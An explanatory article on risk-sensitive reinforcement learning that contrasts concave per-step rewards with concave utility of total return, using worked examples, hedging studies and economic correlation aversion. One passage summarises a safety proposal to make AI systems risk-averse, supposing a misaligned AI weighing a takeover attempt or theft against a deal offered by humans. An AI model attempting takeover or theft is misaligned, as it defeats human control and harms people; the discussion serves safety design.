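# Concave per-step reward versus utility of cumulative return

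## What is the difference between concave rewards and concave utility of the total?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. The usual aim is to maximize the average total reward. The average doesn't reflect spread, so a sure total of 50 and a one-in-twenty chance of 1,000 have the same mean. A designer who cares about spread can use a concave function, such as the square root, whose curve rises less and less steeply. The designer can apply it to each reward before the agent adds them up, or to the sum. These are different objectives, and an agent that is good at one may be poor at the other.

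### States, actions and returns

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023), a survey of the field, uses a three-state example that goes back to Jaquette (1976), retold here with a prospecting robot. The robot starts at its base and can search far away or nearby. If it searches far away, it earns nothing on that step and has a 50% chance of reaching a deposit. If it searches nearby, it earns 1 immediately but has only a 10% chance of reaching one. If the robot doesn't reach a deposit, it ends up on bare ground. A deposit yields 8 and bare ground yields 0. From either one, the robot returns to base and chooses again.

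A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential choice, consists of a set of states s (base, deposit, bare ground), the actions a available in each, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′, and the reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history, but a stationary policy uses only the current state and applies the same rule at every time. For example, "always search far" is stationary, but "search far until the first deposit, then stay nearby" is not, because it depends on whether a deposit has already been found.

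The return, G, is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 1, every reward counts in full, which suits tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. In a task that never ends, a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz set γ to ½ in the example, so a deposit of 8 one step after the robot leaves base adds 4 to the trip's value. A far trip therefore has a value of 0 or 4 with equal probability, for a mean of 2. A nearby trip has a value of 1 with 90% probability and 5 with 10%, for a mean of 1.4.

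To find the policy with the highest expected return, one does not have to compare whole futures. Let V(s) be the best expected return from state s onwards. The Bellman equation ties each of these values to its neighbours:

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

The best value now equals the reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. For the robot, a round trip takes two steps, so the value of being back at base carries a weight of ¼, and the equation at base becomes V = max{2 + V/4, 1.4 + V/4}. Searching far gives the larger value, so V = 8/3 ≈ 2.67. A computer can reach the same answer by starting with all values at zero and applying the equation repeatedly, a procedure called value iteration. The value at base then runs 1, 2, 2.25, 2.5, 2.56 and on towards 2.67. Searching far is better on every pass except the first, when only the immediate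 reward of 1 from searching nearby counts.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state that, under mild conditions, the discounted equation has exactly one solution and some stationary policy attains it. Any process with finitely many states and actions meets these conditions. Many learning algorithms use the same structure. Q-learning, for instance, keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state. After every step, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities in advance. Both the result and these algorithms depend on the objective being an expected sum, which can be split into the current reward and everything after it.

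### One gamble and its certainty equivalent

Suppose the robot makes a single trip and then retires. Searching far gives it a return of 0 or 4 with equal chance. Now let the designer value returns by their square root, U(G) = √G. The two outcomes have utilities 0 and 2, so the expected utility is 1. A sure return of 1 also has utility 1, and the agent is therefore indifferent between the gamble and a sure 1. That sure amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent:

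CE = U⁻¹(E[U(G)])

The risk premium is the mean return minus the certainty equivalent, here 2 − 1 = 1. It is the amount of mean return the agent would give up to remove the uncertainty.

The gap follows from the shape of the curve. A function is concave when a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. The line from the outcome 0 to the outcome 4 passes over the mean, 2, at a height of 1, and this height is the expected utility of the gamble. The curve itself stands at √2, about 1.41, which is the utility of getting 2 for certain. Jensen's inequality is the general statement, true of every concave U and every gamble:

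E[U(G)] ≤ U(E[G])

For an increasing concave U, the certainty equivalent therefore never exceeds the mean. If U is strictly concave, the certainty equivalent of any uncertain return is below its mean, so the agent prefers a sure return to any uncertain return with the same mean. This preference is called risk aversion about return. If U is linear, the certainty equivalent equals the mean and the agent is indifferent to risk.

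| One trip | Possible returns | Mean | Expected square root | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search far | 0 or 4, 50% each | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Search nearby | 1 (90%) or 5 (10%) | 1.4 | 1.12 | 1.26 |

The robot should search far to maximize its average return. Staying nearby maximizes the expected square root but lowers the average return by 0.6.

How strongly a given U avoids risk depends on its bend, but the second derivative U″ alone is a poor measure of that. Doubling U doubles U″ and changes no choice at all. Dividing by the slope U′ removes the problem, and the result, −U″(x)/U′(x), is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion. The second half of the name comes from Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, who connected this local measure to the risk premium. The connection takes two short expansions. Write m for the mean of the gamble,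 σ² for its variance and π for the premium, so that by definition U(m − π) = E[U(G)]. For a small gamble the left side is roughly U(m) − πU′(m). The right side is roughly U(m) + ½σ²U″(m), since the deviations from the mean average out to zero and leave only their squares. Setting the two equal gives π, and with it the approximation

certainty equivalent ≈ mean − ½ × coefficient × variance,

with the coefficient taken at the mean. For the square root the coefficient is 1/(2x), which is ¼ at a mean of 2. A gamble between 1 and 3 has variance 1, and the formula puts its certainty equivalent at 1.875, close to the exact 1.866. The gamble between 0 and 4 has variance 4, and there the formula gives 1.5 where the truth is 1. It is a guide to small risks, and it can mislead badly about large ones.

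The square root's coefficient also falls as x rises. In *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970) restate Pratt's result that a falling coefficient means a smaller premium for the same lottery at higher wealth. Adding a sure 100 to both outcomes of the 0-or-4 gamble reduces its premium from 1 to about 0.01, so the best action can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected.

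Exponential utility, U(x) = −exp(−λx), has the same coefficient of absolute risk aversion, λ, at every x. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a target for training language models, with λ = 0.01 per dollar. For a coin flip between $100 and nothing, the certainty equivalent is about $38, so an agent with this utility would choose a sure $39 over the flip but the flip over a sure $37. The approximation gives $37.50, which is close. Dhoot and colleagues still want the model to accept some gambles, such as a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

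### The two objectives side by side

A single gamble leaves no doubt about where the utility function goes. A task with many steps does. Leaving discounting aside, the two candidates are:

- Per-step utility: E[Σ u(r_t)]
- Utility of return: E[U(Σ r_t)]

With concave rewards, the agent applies a concave function u to each reward and adds up the results. With concave utility of the total, it adds up the rewards first and then applies a concave function U to the sum. For rewards of 9 and then 16, with the square root as both u and U, the first method gives √9 + √16 = 7 and the second gives √(9 + 16) = 5. These values are on different scales, so the meaningful comparison is which policy each method ranks highest.

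With discounting, concave rewards give the objective E[Σ γᵗu(r_t)], and concave utility of the total gives E[U(Σ γᵗr_t)]. The first is still an expected sum, so the ordinary Bellman equation applies once u(r) replaces r. In the second, U applies to the whole sum, so there is no immediate way to separate today's reward from the rest. Bäuerle and Rieder treat this second kind of problem in general in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. They optimise the certainty equivalent U⁻¹(E[U(total)]), which ranks policies exactly as E[U(total)] does because U⁻¹ is increasing. Most of their paper concerns minimising costs, where a convex U is the risk-averse one, but they also give the version for rewards.

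The two objectives are equivalent in some cases. If u(r) = br and U(G) = bG for some positive b, both equal b times the expected return, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. (Adding a constant to u doesn't change how policies rank when the number of steps is fixed. If the agent can prolong the episode, the constant acts as a bonus or penalty for length.) If u = U, the objectives are also identical when the episode has only one step. The same is true of an undiscounted board game with a score only at the end, provided u(0) = 0, because earlier steps add nothing to either sum. Outside such cases, the two objectives can rank policies differently.

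In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) describe the designer's task as expressing what they want of an agent as an objective on which better agents score higher. Expected utility of return is one of the objectives they study. A designer who wants to use a concave function such as the square root must therefore specify whether it applies to each step's reward or to the total return, because the phrase "concave reward" leaves this open.

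### Why want risk aversion about a total at all?

A concave U can lower the average return, which matters if reward counts dollars and the designer values each dollar equally. Over many independent runs, the policy with the highest mean will almost surely earn the most, and the robot that stays nearby gives up 30% of its average return for one trip. A concave U can still make sense if the designer has only one run, or if a single bad run could cause a loss that no later gain can repair. Another reason to use one concerns the agent's own conduct.

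Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. Shulman had already proposed something similar in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*. Suppose an AI has goals its developers did not intend and thinks a takeover attempt has a 50% chance of success. If it is risk-neutral in resources, it would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe's resources. If it instead has exponential utility with λ = 0.01 per dollar, an offer of about $394 is enough, even if it sees only a 51% chance that humans will honour the deal. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because with λ ten times higher, an AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of receiving the $394.

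A concave U in this role does not have to mean that the agent loses interest in reward as it accumulates more. Forethought points out that differences in utility show only an agent's preferences between gambles, not how hard it will work for the next dollar. A designer can therefore consider every unit of reward equally useful and still want an agent that declines gambles with a small chance of a huge total.

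Forethought defines the wealth in its utility function as the AI's net worth plus the present value of its future payments, so its proposal concerns concave utility of the total, not concave per-step rewards. Dhoot and colleagues test their models on option menus that pose one choice at a time. The two objectives agree in this one-step case, so we cannot tell from a good score which one a model would follow over a long task. The designer of an agent that collects reward over thousands of steps has to know which behaviour each objective produces and which objective the agent can learn.

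## Why do concave rewards not produce aversion to risk in the total?

A concave function on each step's reward makes an agent dislike gambles within a single step. The risk in the total also depends on how rewards at different steps are correlated. If a low reward at the first step tends to be followed by a low reward at the second, the total is riskier than if it tends to be followed by a high one, yet the expected sum of per-step utilities can be the same in both cases.

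### The proof from single-step distributions

The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, even when the terms depend on one another. Therefore:

E[Σ u(r_t)] = Σ E[u(r_t)]

Each term on the right depends only on the distribution of the reward at step t under the policy. So two policies with the same reward distribution at every step have the same per-step utility, whatever u is. This also holds with discounting, which only multiplies each term by γᵗ. When U is curved, E[U(G)] does not split into one-step terms, because the distribution of a sum depends on which rewards occur together.

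Suppose an agent must choose one of three machines. Each machine pays out twice, and each payment is 0 or 2 with equal chance. The machines differ only in how the second payment relates to the first. All three have a mean return of 2.

| Second payment | Return | Variance of return | Per-step square roots | Expected square root of return | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always matches the first | 0 or 4, 50% each | 4 | 1.414 | 1 | 1 |
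| Independent of the first | 0 (25%), 2 (50%), 4 (25%) | 2 | 1.414 | 1.207 | 1.46 |
| Always differs from the first | 2 for certain | 0 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 2 |

An agent with concave rewards is indifferent between a sure total of 2 and an even chance of 4 or nothing. If the machine with the sure total paid 1.99 instead of 2, the agent would prefer the all-or-nothing machine. A more sharply curved function would not help, because every u gives both machines the same score, u(0) + u(2). Nor would using a different function at each step. To distinguish the machines, the second reward would have to depend on the first payment as well, which a function of r_t alone cannot do.

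*Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues, 2026) describes a non-linear function of each reward as a subjective weighting of outcomes more than a measure of risk. The proof supports this. Applying u to each reward changes what the agent adds up, but the agent still maximises an ordinary expected sum, so it is risk-neutral about the total of u(r).

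### A gamble that is riskier and worse on average

A more serious fault than indifference to correlation is that the agent sometimes accepts gambles with a lower mean. Suppose one action gives a certain reward of 4 in the first step and nothing in the next five. The other depends on a coin flip, giving 1 in each of the six steps on heads and nothing on tails. If the square root is applied to each step's reward, the certain reward has a value of √4 = 2 and the gamble has a value of ½ × 6 = 3. The agent takes the gamble, although its mean return is 3 instead of 4 and it leaves the agent with nothing half the time. If the square root is applied to the total return instead, the gamble has an expected utility of ½√6, about 1.22, and a certainty equivalent of only 1.5, so the agent chooses the certain 4.

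The agent still prefers the gamble to the sure 4 at much worse odds, such as a 1% chance of receiving 1 in every one of 300 steps. The gamble's per-step value is again 3, but its certainty equivalent under the square root of the return is 0.03.

Making the reward function more concave in response to this behaviour would make the problem worse. With a reward of r raised to the power α, the sure payment is worth 4^α, while the coin flip is worth 3 for every α, since 1 to any power is 1. The agent takes the sure 4 when α is 1 (no curvature), but takes the gamble for every α below about 0.79. Stronger curvature lowers the value of the one large payment relative to the six small ones that make up the gamble.

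The gamble receives no extra penalty for its uncertainty because every reward in it is either 0 or 1. If all the rewards in a task are either 0 or some fixed amount c, and u(0) = 0, then the sum of u(r_t) is u(c)/c times the return, so the agent ranks policies exactly as a risk-neutral agent would. Many tasks give a fixed reward for each success, such as a parcel delivered or a level completed, and in those tasks a concave per-step function does not change the agent's ranking.

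A random ending has the same effect. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks. One model always lasts 10 steps, and another lasts 1 or 21 steps with equal probability, a mean of 11. The expected sum of per-step utilities is higher for the second model under any increasing u with u(0) = 0, but the expected square root of the return is higher for the first (3.16 versus 2.79).

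### Sure rewards and the length of a step

The two objectives can rank returns differently even when the outcomes are certain. With a square-root per-step reward, a reward of 3 in one step has a value of √3, about 1.73, while a reward of 1 in each of two steps has a value of 2. The agent therefore prefers a sure return of 2 to a sure return of 3. No increasing U could produce that choice, because U(3) would be greater than U(2).

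Per-step utility also undermines the certainty equivalent, because the value of a sequence of rewards no longer depends only on their total. With a square-root utility, a sure return of 3 has a value of 1.73 if it arrives at once and 3 if it arrives as three rewards of 1. No single sure return therefore matches a gamble, so the agent's degree of risk aversion about its total is not well defined.

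The number of steps is often an engineering choice. A robot's controller may record reward once a second or a hundred times a second while the robot does exactly the same thing. If a sure reward r arrives in n equal parts, its per-step value is n·u(r/n). Suppose u(0) = 0 and u has a finite slope u′(0) at zero. For small x, u(x) is close to u′(0)·x, so for large n

n·u(r/n) ≈ n·u′(0)·r/n = u′(0)·r

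The curvature disappears, leaving a value proportional to the reward. This limit doesn't apply to the square root, whose slope at zero is infinite. Its value is n√(r/n) = √(nr), which grows without bound as n increases. The table shows both cases for a total reward of 4. The smooth function is 1 − e^(−x), which is exponential utility with λ = 1, shifted up by 1 so that it starts at zero.

| Number of equal parts | Square root | 1 − e^(−x) |
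|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.53 |
| 100 | 20 | 3.92 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 4.00 |

With the smooth function, speeding up the controller makes the agent closer to risk-neutral about steady income. With the square root, going from one step per second to a hundred multiplies the value of a steady income by ten but doesn't change the value of a payment that arrives in a single instant. In both cases, the agent's preferences change even though its environment hasn't. Without discounting, the utility of return is U(4) in every row.

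### The missing covariances

A second-order expansion shows which part of the risk per-step utility includes. Write m_t for the mean of the reward at step t and m for the mean return. Expanding u around each m_t, in the same way as for a single gamble, gives

E[Σ u(r_t)] ≈ Σ u(m_t) + ½ Σ u″(m_t) Var(r_t)

For a concave u the second derivative u″ is negative or zero, so the last sum is a penalty on the variance of each reward. Expanding U around m gives

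E[U(G)] ≈ U(m) + ½ U″(m) Var(G)

and the variance of a sum is

Var(G) = Σ Var(r_t) + 2 Σ_{s<t} Cov(r_s, r_t)

The covariance of two rewards is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Per-step utility leaves out these covariances. For the three machines, each payment has variance 1 and the covariance is 1, 0 or −1, which gives the variances of 4, 2 and 0 in the first table. A task with 100 steps has 100 variances and 4,950 pairs of steps, each with its own covariance. If a single early event affects everything that follows, nearly all the risk in the total can come from the covariances.

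For a quadratic function the expansion is exact, and researchers have studied this case closely under another name. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, propose to penalise what they call reward volatility. To compute it, one pools the rewards from all steps and all episodes, gives later steps less weight if there is discounting, and takes the variance of the pool. Cacciamani and colleagues show that when the number of steps is fixed, the policies with the best trade-off between expected return and this volatility are ones that maximise an ordinary expected sum of r − β′r², for some positive β′. That is a concave per-step reward, at least in form. (It stops increasing once r passes 1/(2β′).)

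Bisi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure drops the correlations between rewards at different times. Their defence is a bound. If ν² is the reward volatility, then

Var(G) ≤ ν² / (1 − γ)²

A policy with very little volatility must therefore have a fairly certain return. The bound is exact in the worst case, when every step's reward is the same random amount, and loose otherwise. With γ = 0.99, it allows the variance of the return to be 10,000 times the volatility. If the rewards are independent and have the same distribution, the variance is only about 50 times the volatility. Two policies with equal volatility can therefore differ greatly in the risk of their totals, and an agent that minimises volatility has no reason to choose the safer one.

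High reward volatility also doesn't imply a risky return. Cacciamani and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the agent chooses a number a. The first reward is a random draw with mean a and standard deviation |a|, and the second is 1 minus the first. The return is always 1, so an agent that cares only about the return is indifferent to a. An agent that minimises reward volatility chooses a = ¼, and an agent rewarded with r − β′r² makes the same choice.

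An example from Bisi and colleagues contains no randomness. An agent can repeat either of two actions, and both give a discounted return of zero, but the rewards swing about ten times as widely under one as under the other. Both actions have zero return variance, but the one with wider swings has a hundred times the reward volatility. Bisi and colleagues count this in favour of their measure, since it reflects the large loss along the way. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, treat the same property as a defect, because a measure of risk in the return should be zero when nothing is uncertain. Luo and colleagues are right about risk in the total. The agent knows every reward in advance, so its preference for smaller swings is a preference for smooth reward over time.

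Luo and colleagues also show how this can interfere with learning. In their maze, an agent can reach a goal by a short path through a square with a random reward, or by a slightly longer path on which every reward is certain. The longer path always has zero return variance, but its per-step variance is 10 when the goal reward is 10 and about 36 when it is 20. Raising the goal reward therefore makes the certain path look riskier. The method they examine trains the agent on a reward of r − λr² + 2λry, where y is the current average reward per step. With λ = 0.1 and a goal reward of 20, the squared term alone subtracts 40, turning the reward into a penalty. In their experiments, this kind of modification kept the agent from reaching the goal. An increasing function such as the square root would not turn the reward into a penalty this way, but certain rewards would still be treated as risky.

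### When a per-step penalty is enough

Concave rewards penalise spread within a step, which is the only risk in a one-step task. The penalty can also work over many steps if the covariances between steps are zero, because Var(G) is then the sum of the per-step variances and the second-order penalty includes all of them.

Finance offers the most developed case. A bank that has sold an option owes its customer a payoff that depends on a share price, and it trades the shares to offset that obligation. This is hedging, and the natural reward at each step is the profit or loss since the last one. Fathi and Hientzsch (2023), in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents*, set out how earlier work by Kolm and Ritter gets from the total to the steps. Kolm and Ritter begin with the mean and variance of final wealth. They assume that wealth moves like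 a random walk, so that its changes are uncorrelated, and replace the variance of the total with the sum of the variances at each step. A further approximation replaces each variance with the average square of the profit or loss. The reward at each step is then

r − (λ/2) r²

where r is the profit or loss and λ sets how heavily variance counts. *Hedging using reinforcement learning* (2020) uses an objective of the same additive kind, in which each reward is the utility of a change in wealth.

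Cacciamani and colleagues describe this reasoning as heuristic. The second approximation relies on the average profit per step being small, because the average square is the variance plus the square of the mean. For a day with an average profit of 1 and a standard deviation of 20, the average square is 401 and the variance is 400, so the difference hardly matters. If the average profit were also 20, the average square would be twice the variance, and the reward would penalize the agent for earning money reliably.

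The assumption of uncorrelated changes is more plausible in hedging than in most other tasks. If the expected profit at each step is zero whatever has happened before, no trading rule can make profits at different steps correlated. Transaction costs weaken this result only somewhat. In other tasks, the agent's own behaviour often causes correlation. A robot that damages a wheel on the first day gets less reward on every later day, and its policy determines how likely the damage is. The approximation may then hold for a cautious policy but fail for a reckless one, and the agent has to compare the two correctly.

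Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026), in *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, follow Kolm and Ritter in using a mean-variance objective. They train an agent on simulated prices and apply it to S&P 500 index options from 2019 to 2022. The agent trades both the index and a second option, and its profit and loss varies less than under a standard hedge with the same two instruments, at comparable transaction costs. This is good evidence that the approach can work on a problem that suits it. They designed the simulated market without a profitable trend, so the agent could improve its score only by reducing variance and costs, and there were few steady gains to mistake for risk.

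Zero correlation is not enough, because the curvature must also suit the size of the total. Take 100 independent steps that each pay 0 or 2 with equal chance. Under the square root, the certainty equivalent of one step is 0.5, so an agent with this concave reward would prefer a sure 0.6 at every step and end up with 60. The gambles would pay 100 on average, with about a 1 in 25,000 chance of paying 60 or less. When the square root is applied to the return instead, the certainty equivalent of all 100 gambles together is about 99.75, so a risk-averse agent should accept them.

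The cause is that the square root's coefficient of absolute risk aversion, 1/(2x), falls from ½ at the mean of one step to 1/200 at the mean of the total. A designer who uses the same function for both therefore gets far too much caution about small independent gambles and too little about gambles that affect many steps at once. The hedging reward avoids this because the same λ multiplies the variance of each step and the variance of the total.

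Traders may care about more than the final total. *CVA Hedging by Risk-Averse Stochastic-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a large loss halfway through the trading period, which traders cannot accept even if a gain by the end is very likely. A penalty on each step's result directly expresses part of what these traders want, which is a good reason to use one, but it still does not measure risk in the total.

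### Averaging a reward before applying the function

Even the spread within a step can disappear before training begins. In many tasks the reward depends on where the agent lands as well as on its action, so the reward function has the form r(s, a, s′). Programmers often replace it with its average over the possible next states:

r′(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) r(s, a, s′)

This simplification doesn't change the expected return, because the mean of the sum depends only on the means of its parts. Ma and Yu (2018) show in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that it does change the distribution of the return, and therefore any objective that depends on risk. They add that ordinary Q-learning implies the same simplification, since the values it learns are averages.

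The prospecting robot's choice depends on whether the designer credits each search with its average value or its actual outcome. With average values, the reward is 2 for searching far and 1.4 for searching nearby. The square roots are 1.41 and 1.18, so the robot searches far. If the designer credits the actual outcome of the trip instead, the robot stays nearby, as it did under the square root of the return.

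Ma and Yu's example is a small shop that can store two items. An order costs 4 plus 2 per item, each item in stock at the start of a period costs 1 to store, and each sale brings in 8. Demand is 0, 1 or 2 items, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. If the shop is empty and orders two items, its reward for the period is −8, 0 or 8, depending on demand. The average is 0, so the simplification replaces the random reward in the shop's riskiest situation with a certain reward of 0.

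Ma and Yu fix one ordering policy, set γ to 0.95 and estimate the distribution of the return, first with the original rewards and then with averaged ones. They compare each estimate with simulations and measure the error as the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves, which give the probability that the return is at or below each level. The error is about 0.145 with averaged rewards and 0.012 with the original ones. Both estimates assume that the return is roughly normal, so that assumption cannot account for the difference. Averaging reduces the variance because it removes the differences between outcomes of the same situation, leaving only those between situations. Ma and Yu also calculate the highest probability of exceeding a given return that any deterministic stationary policy can achieve. Averaging changes that probability by up to 15 percentage points.

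One way to avoid the averaging error is to treat each transition as a state and attach the actual reward to it. This preserves the whole sequence of rewards, and therefore the distribution of the return. In the most general version, a task with 100 states, 5 actions and 10 possible rewards could need about 500,000 states. The larger state includes the latest reward but not the running total, so it does not make an agent risk-averse about the return.

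For per-step utility, a simpler remedy is to apply u to each reward before averaging over the next states. The resulting average is a valid reward for this objective because the objective is itself a sum of such averages. Utility of return has no equivalent shortcut, since U applies to the sum of the rewards the agent actually received.

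## What do concave rewards express instead?

Concave rewards express a preference for an even flow of reward over time. Suppose an agent gathers food that spoils overnight, and its reward each day is the amount it has to eat. Extra food today cannot replace a missing meal tomorrow, whereas only the total would matter if the food kept. A designer might therefore reasonably take the square root of each day's food and add up the results. Having 9 units on one day and 1 on the next is then worth √9 + √1 = 4. Having 4 units on both days is also worth 4, so the agent would give up to 2 of its 10 units to make the days equal.

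The general rule is Jensen's inequality again, with steps in place of random outcomes. If n sure rewards add up to a fixed total R, then

Σ u(r_t) ≤ n·u(R/n)

and the even split on the right is the best one. Discounting tilts the ideal split towards the early days. Under the square root, each day's ration should be γ² times the one before, which makes it 19% smaller when γ = 0.9.

### One curve for two attitudes

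Economists use the same objective to model how people spend over a lifetime. In their time-additive model, a person maximises E[Σ γᵗu(c_t)], where c_t is consumption in period t. A common choice is u(c) = c^(1−k)/(1−k), where a higher k means more curvature and k = ½ gives the square root, up to a constant factor. The coefficient of relative risk aversion (the Arrow–Pratt coefficient multiplied by c) equals k at every level of consumption.

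The same k determines how willing the person is to move consumption between periods. Suppose that each unit saved today becomes R units tomorrow. The person saves until one more unit would bring no gain, which happens when u′(c₁) = γR·u′(c₂). For the power function this gives

c₂/c₁ = (γR)^(1/k)

A 1% rise in R therefore raises the ratio of tomorrow's consumption to today's by about 1/k percent. Economists call 1/k the elasticity of intertemporal substitution.

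A designer who picks u cannot set these two attitudes separately. The agent in the food example values 9 units followed by 1 the same as 4 on both days, so it must also value an even chance of 9 or 1 on a single day the same as a sure 4. *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem this causes in economics. People seem to shift little consumption between periods, and the model can match that only with implausibly high risk aversion. For example, an elasticity of 0.1 requires k = 10, and a person with that k would prefer a sure 9% rise in consumption to a coin flip between doubling it and leaving it unchanged.

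### Correlation aversion

Per-step utility cannot tell a machine whose two payments always match from one whose payments always differ. Economists call the missing attitude correlation aversion. The idea goes back to Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, who defined it for any outcome with several attributes. Van den Heuvel (2008), in *Temporal Risk Aversion and Asset Prices*, restates the definition for a consumer who lives for two periods and faces two gambles:

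- Consumption is low in both periods or high in both, with equal chance.
- Consumption is low and then high, or high and then low, with equal chance.

Both gambles give the same odds in each period, but only the first can leave the consumer poor for life. A consumer is correlation averse if they prefer the second gamble whatever the low and high levels are. Replacing the second gamble with independent draws in each period gives an equivalent definition, because independent draws are an even mixture of the two gambles and so their expected utility is halfway between.

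*Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Stanca, 2023) compares a single coin toss that fixes consumption in all later periods with a new toss in every period. With the single toss, the consumer also learns future consumption earlier. If the consumer cannot act on this information, it has no value under the expected utility of a consumption stream, but it can have value under the recursive preferences that Stanca studies, such as Epstein–Zin preferences.

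Richard's test for correlation aversion uses the cross-derivative U₁₂ = ∂²U/∂c₁∂c₂, which measures how one more unit in the first period changes the value of one more unit in the second. Write L and H for the low and high levels. The advantage of the mixed gamble over the matched one is half of

U(L, H) + U(H, L) − U(L, L) − U(H, H)

and this expression equals minus the integral of U₁₂ over the square between L and H. A consumer is therefore correlation averse when U₁₂ is negative. In an additive objective, U = u(c₁) + v(c₂), the derivative with respect to c₁ is u′(c₁). It does not contain c₂, so U₁₂ is zero for every u and v. The converse is also true: if U₁₂ is zero everywhere, U must be a sum of this kind.

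The lack of correlation aversion is also what ties the two attitudes in the previous section to one curve. Bommier (2003), in *Risk Aversion, Intertemporal Elasticity of Substitution and Correlation Aversion*, showed that the gap between relative risk aversion and the inverse of the elasticity depends in a simple way on correlation aversion. When consumption is the same in two periods that count equally, the formula that Andersen and colleagues give reduces to

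relative risk aversion − 1/elasticity = c × ρ

where ρ = −2U₁₂/(U₁ + U₂) is the coefficient of correlation aversion, and U₁ and U₂ are the ordinary derivatives. If ρ is zero, the two attitudes have to match.

Andersen and colleagues tested for correlation aversion in a representative sample of 413 Danish adults in 2009. Each participant made 40 choices between a pair of payments, one large and one small, and a gamble that made both large or both small. The payments were between two weeks and a year apart. Other tasks measured willingness to wait and risk aversion about payments on a single date, so that the researchers could separate these from correlation aversion. They estimate that an even chance of 3,850 kroner on both dates or 100 kroner on both carries a risk premium of 1,522 kroner, of which correlation aversion accounts for 612.

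The figures assume that people's utility functions are power functions, but *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion* (2023) reports correlation aversion on average using a method that assumes no particular model, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on that assumption. Van den Heuvel sees no compelling reason beyond mathematical convenience to assume that people are indifferent to correlation. So if the aim is to copy human caution about long-run risk, the additive model's popularity in economics is a poor reason to give an agent concave rewards.

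### A concave function around the sum

Kihlstrom and Mirman proposed a remedy in 1974, in *Risk Aversion with Many Commodities*. Applied to consumption over time, it keeps the sum of utilities and puts a second function, Φ, around it:

E[Φ(Σ γᵗu(c_t))]

With two periods, the cross-derivative is γΦ″(S)·u′(c₁)·u′(c₂), where S is the sum inside the brackets. It is negative whenever Φ″ is negative, so a strictly concave Φ produces correlation aversion. De Gennaro Aquino, Desmettre and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium control theory for Kihlstrom–Mirman preferences in continuous time*, explain that u alone determines trade-offs between periods under certainty, while attitudes to risk depend on both u and Φ.

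Per-step utility and utility of return are both special cases of this form:

| u, on each step | Φ, around the sum | Objective | Preference among sure rewards | Attitude to correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | Expected return | Highest return | Indifferent |
| Concave | Linear | Per-step utility | Even flow | Indifferent |
| Linear | Concave | Utility of return | Highest return | Averse |
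| Concave | Concave | Full Kihlstrom–Mirman form | Even flow | Averse |

A designer who wants both an even flow and a safe total can therefore have both, with a separate function for each.

Van den Heuvel uses a version with two parameters, k, which sets the desire for an even flow, and α, which is the relative risk aversion to a gamble that scales consumption in every period by the same factor. The objective is additive when α = k and correlation averse when α > k. When k = 0, the objective is a power utility of the return.

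In Van den Heuvel's version, relative risk aversion also depends on how long a gamble lasts. If consumption is constant over n periods and there is no discounting, relative risk aversion towards a gamble in just one period is

k + (α − k)/n

For the square root of the return, k = 0 and α = ½, so this is 1/(2n), which shrinks as the task gets longer. When the square root is applied to each reward instead, it stays at ½ for any number of steps, which is why the agent with concave rewards turned down 100 small independent gambles.

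A drawback of a concave Φ is that the agent's choices depend on the reward it has already collected. For example, an agent might value the square root of its total reward and have already collected 100. It then prefers an even chance of gaining 0 or 4 to a sure gain of 1.2. If it restarts its sum at zero, it prefers the sure 1.2 instead. An agent that restarts its sum will therefore abandon plans it made earlier, which is called dynamic inconsistency.

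Van den Heuvel avoids this by keeping past consumption in the sum. Kihlstrom (2009), in *Risk aversion and the elasticity of substitution in general dynamic portfolio theory*, instead lets the consumer ignore the past and looks for a consistent plan. The consumer's later selves are treated as players in a game, and a plan is consistent if no self gains by deviating when later selves follow it. De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues extend this approach to continuous time. The approach makes behaviour predictable, but the resulting plan may not be the one the consumer would choose at the start.

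### Penalising uneven rewards on purpose

Some reinforcement learning researchers want steady rewards for their own sake. Bisi and colleagues, who proposed reward volatility, accept that the variance of the return can be a suitable risk measure for a long-term investment judged on its year-end profit. But they argue that most investors check their results more often, so a trader needs steady daily profits.

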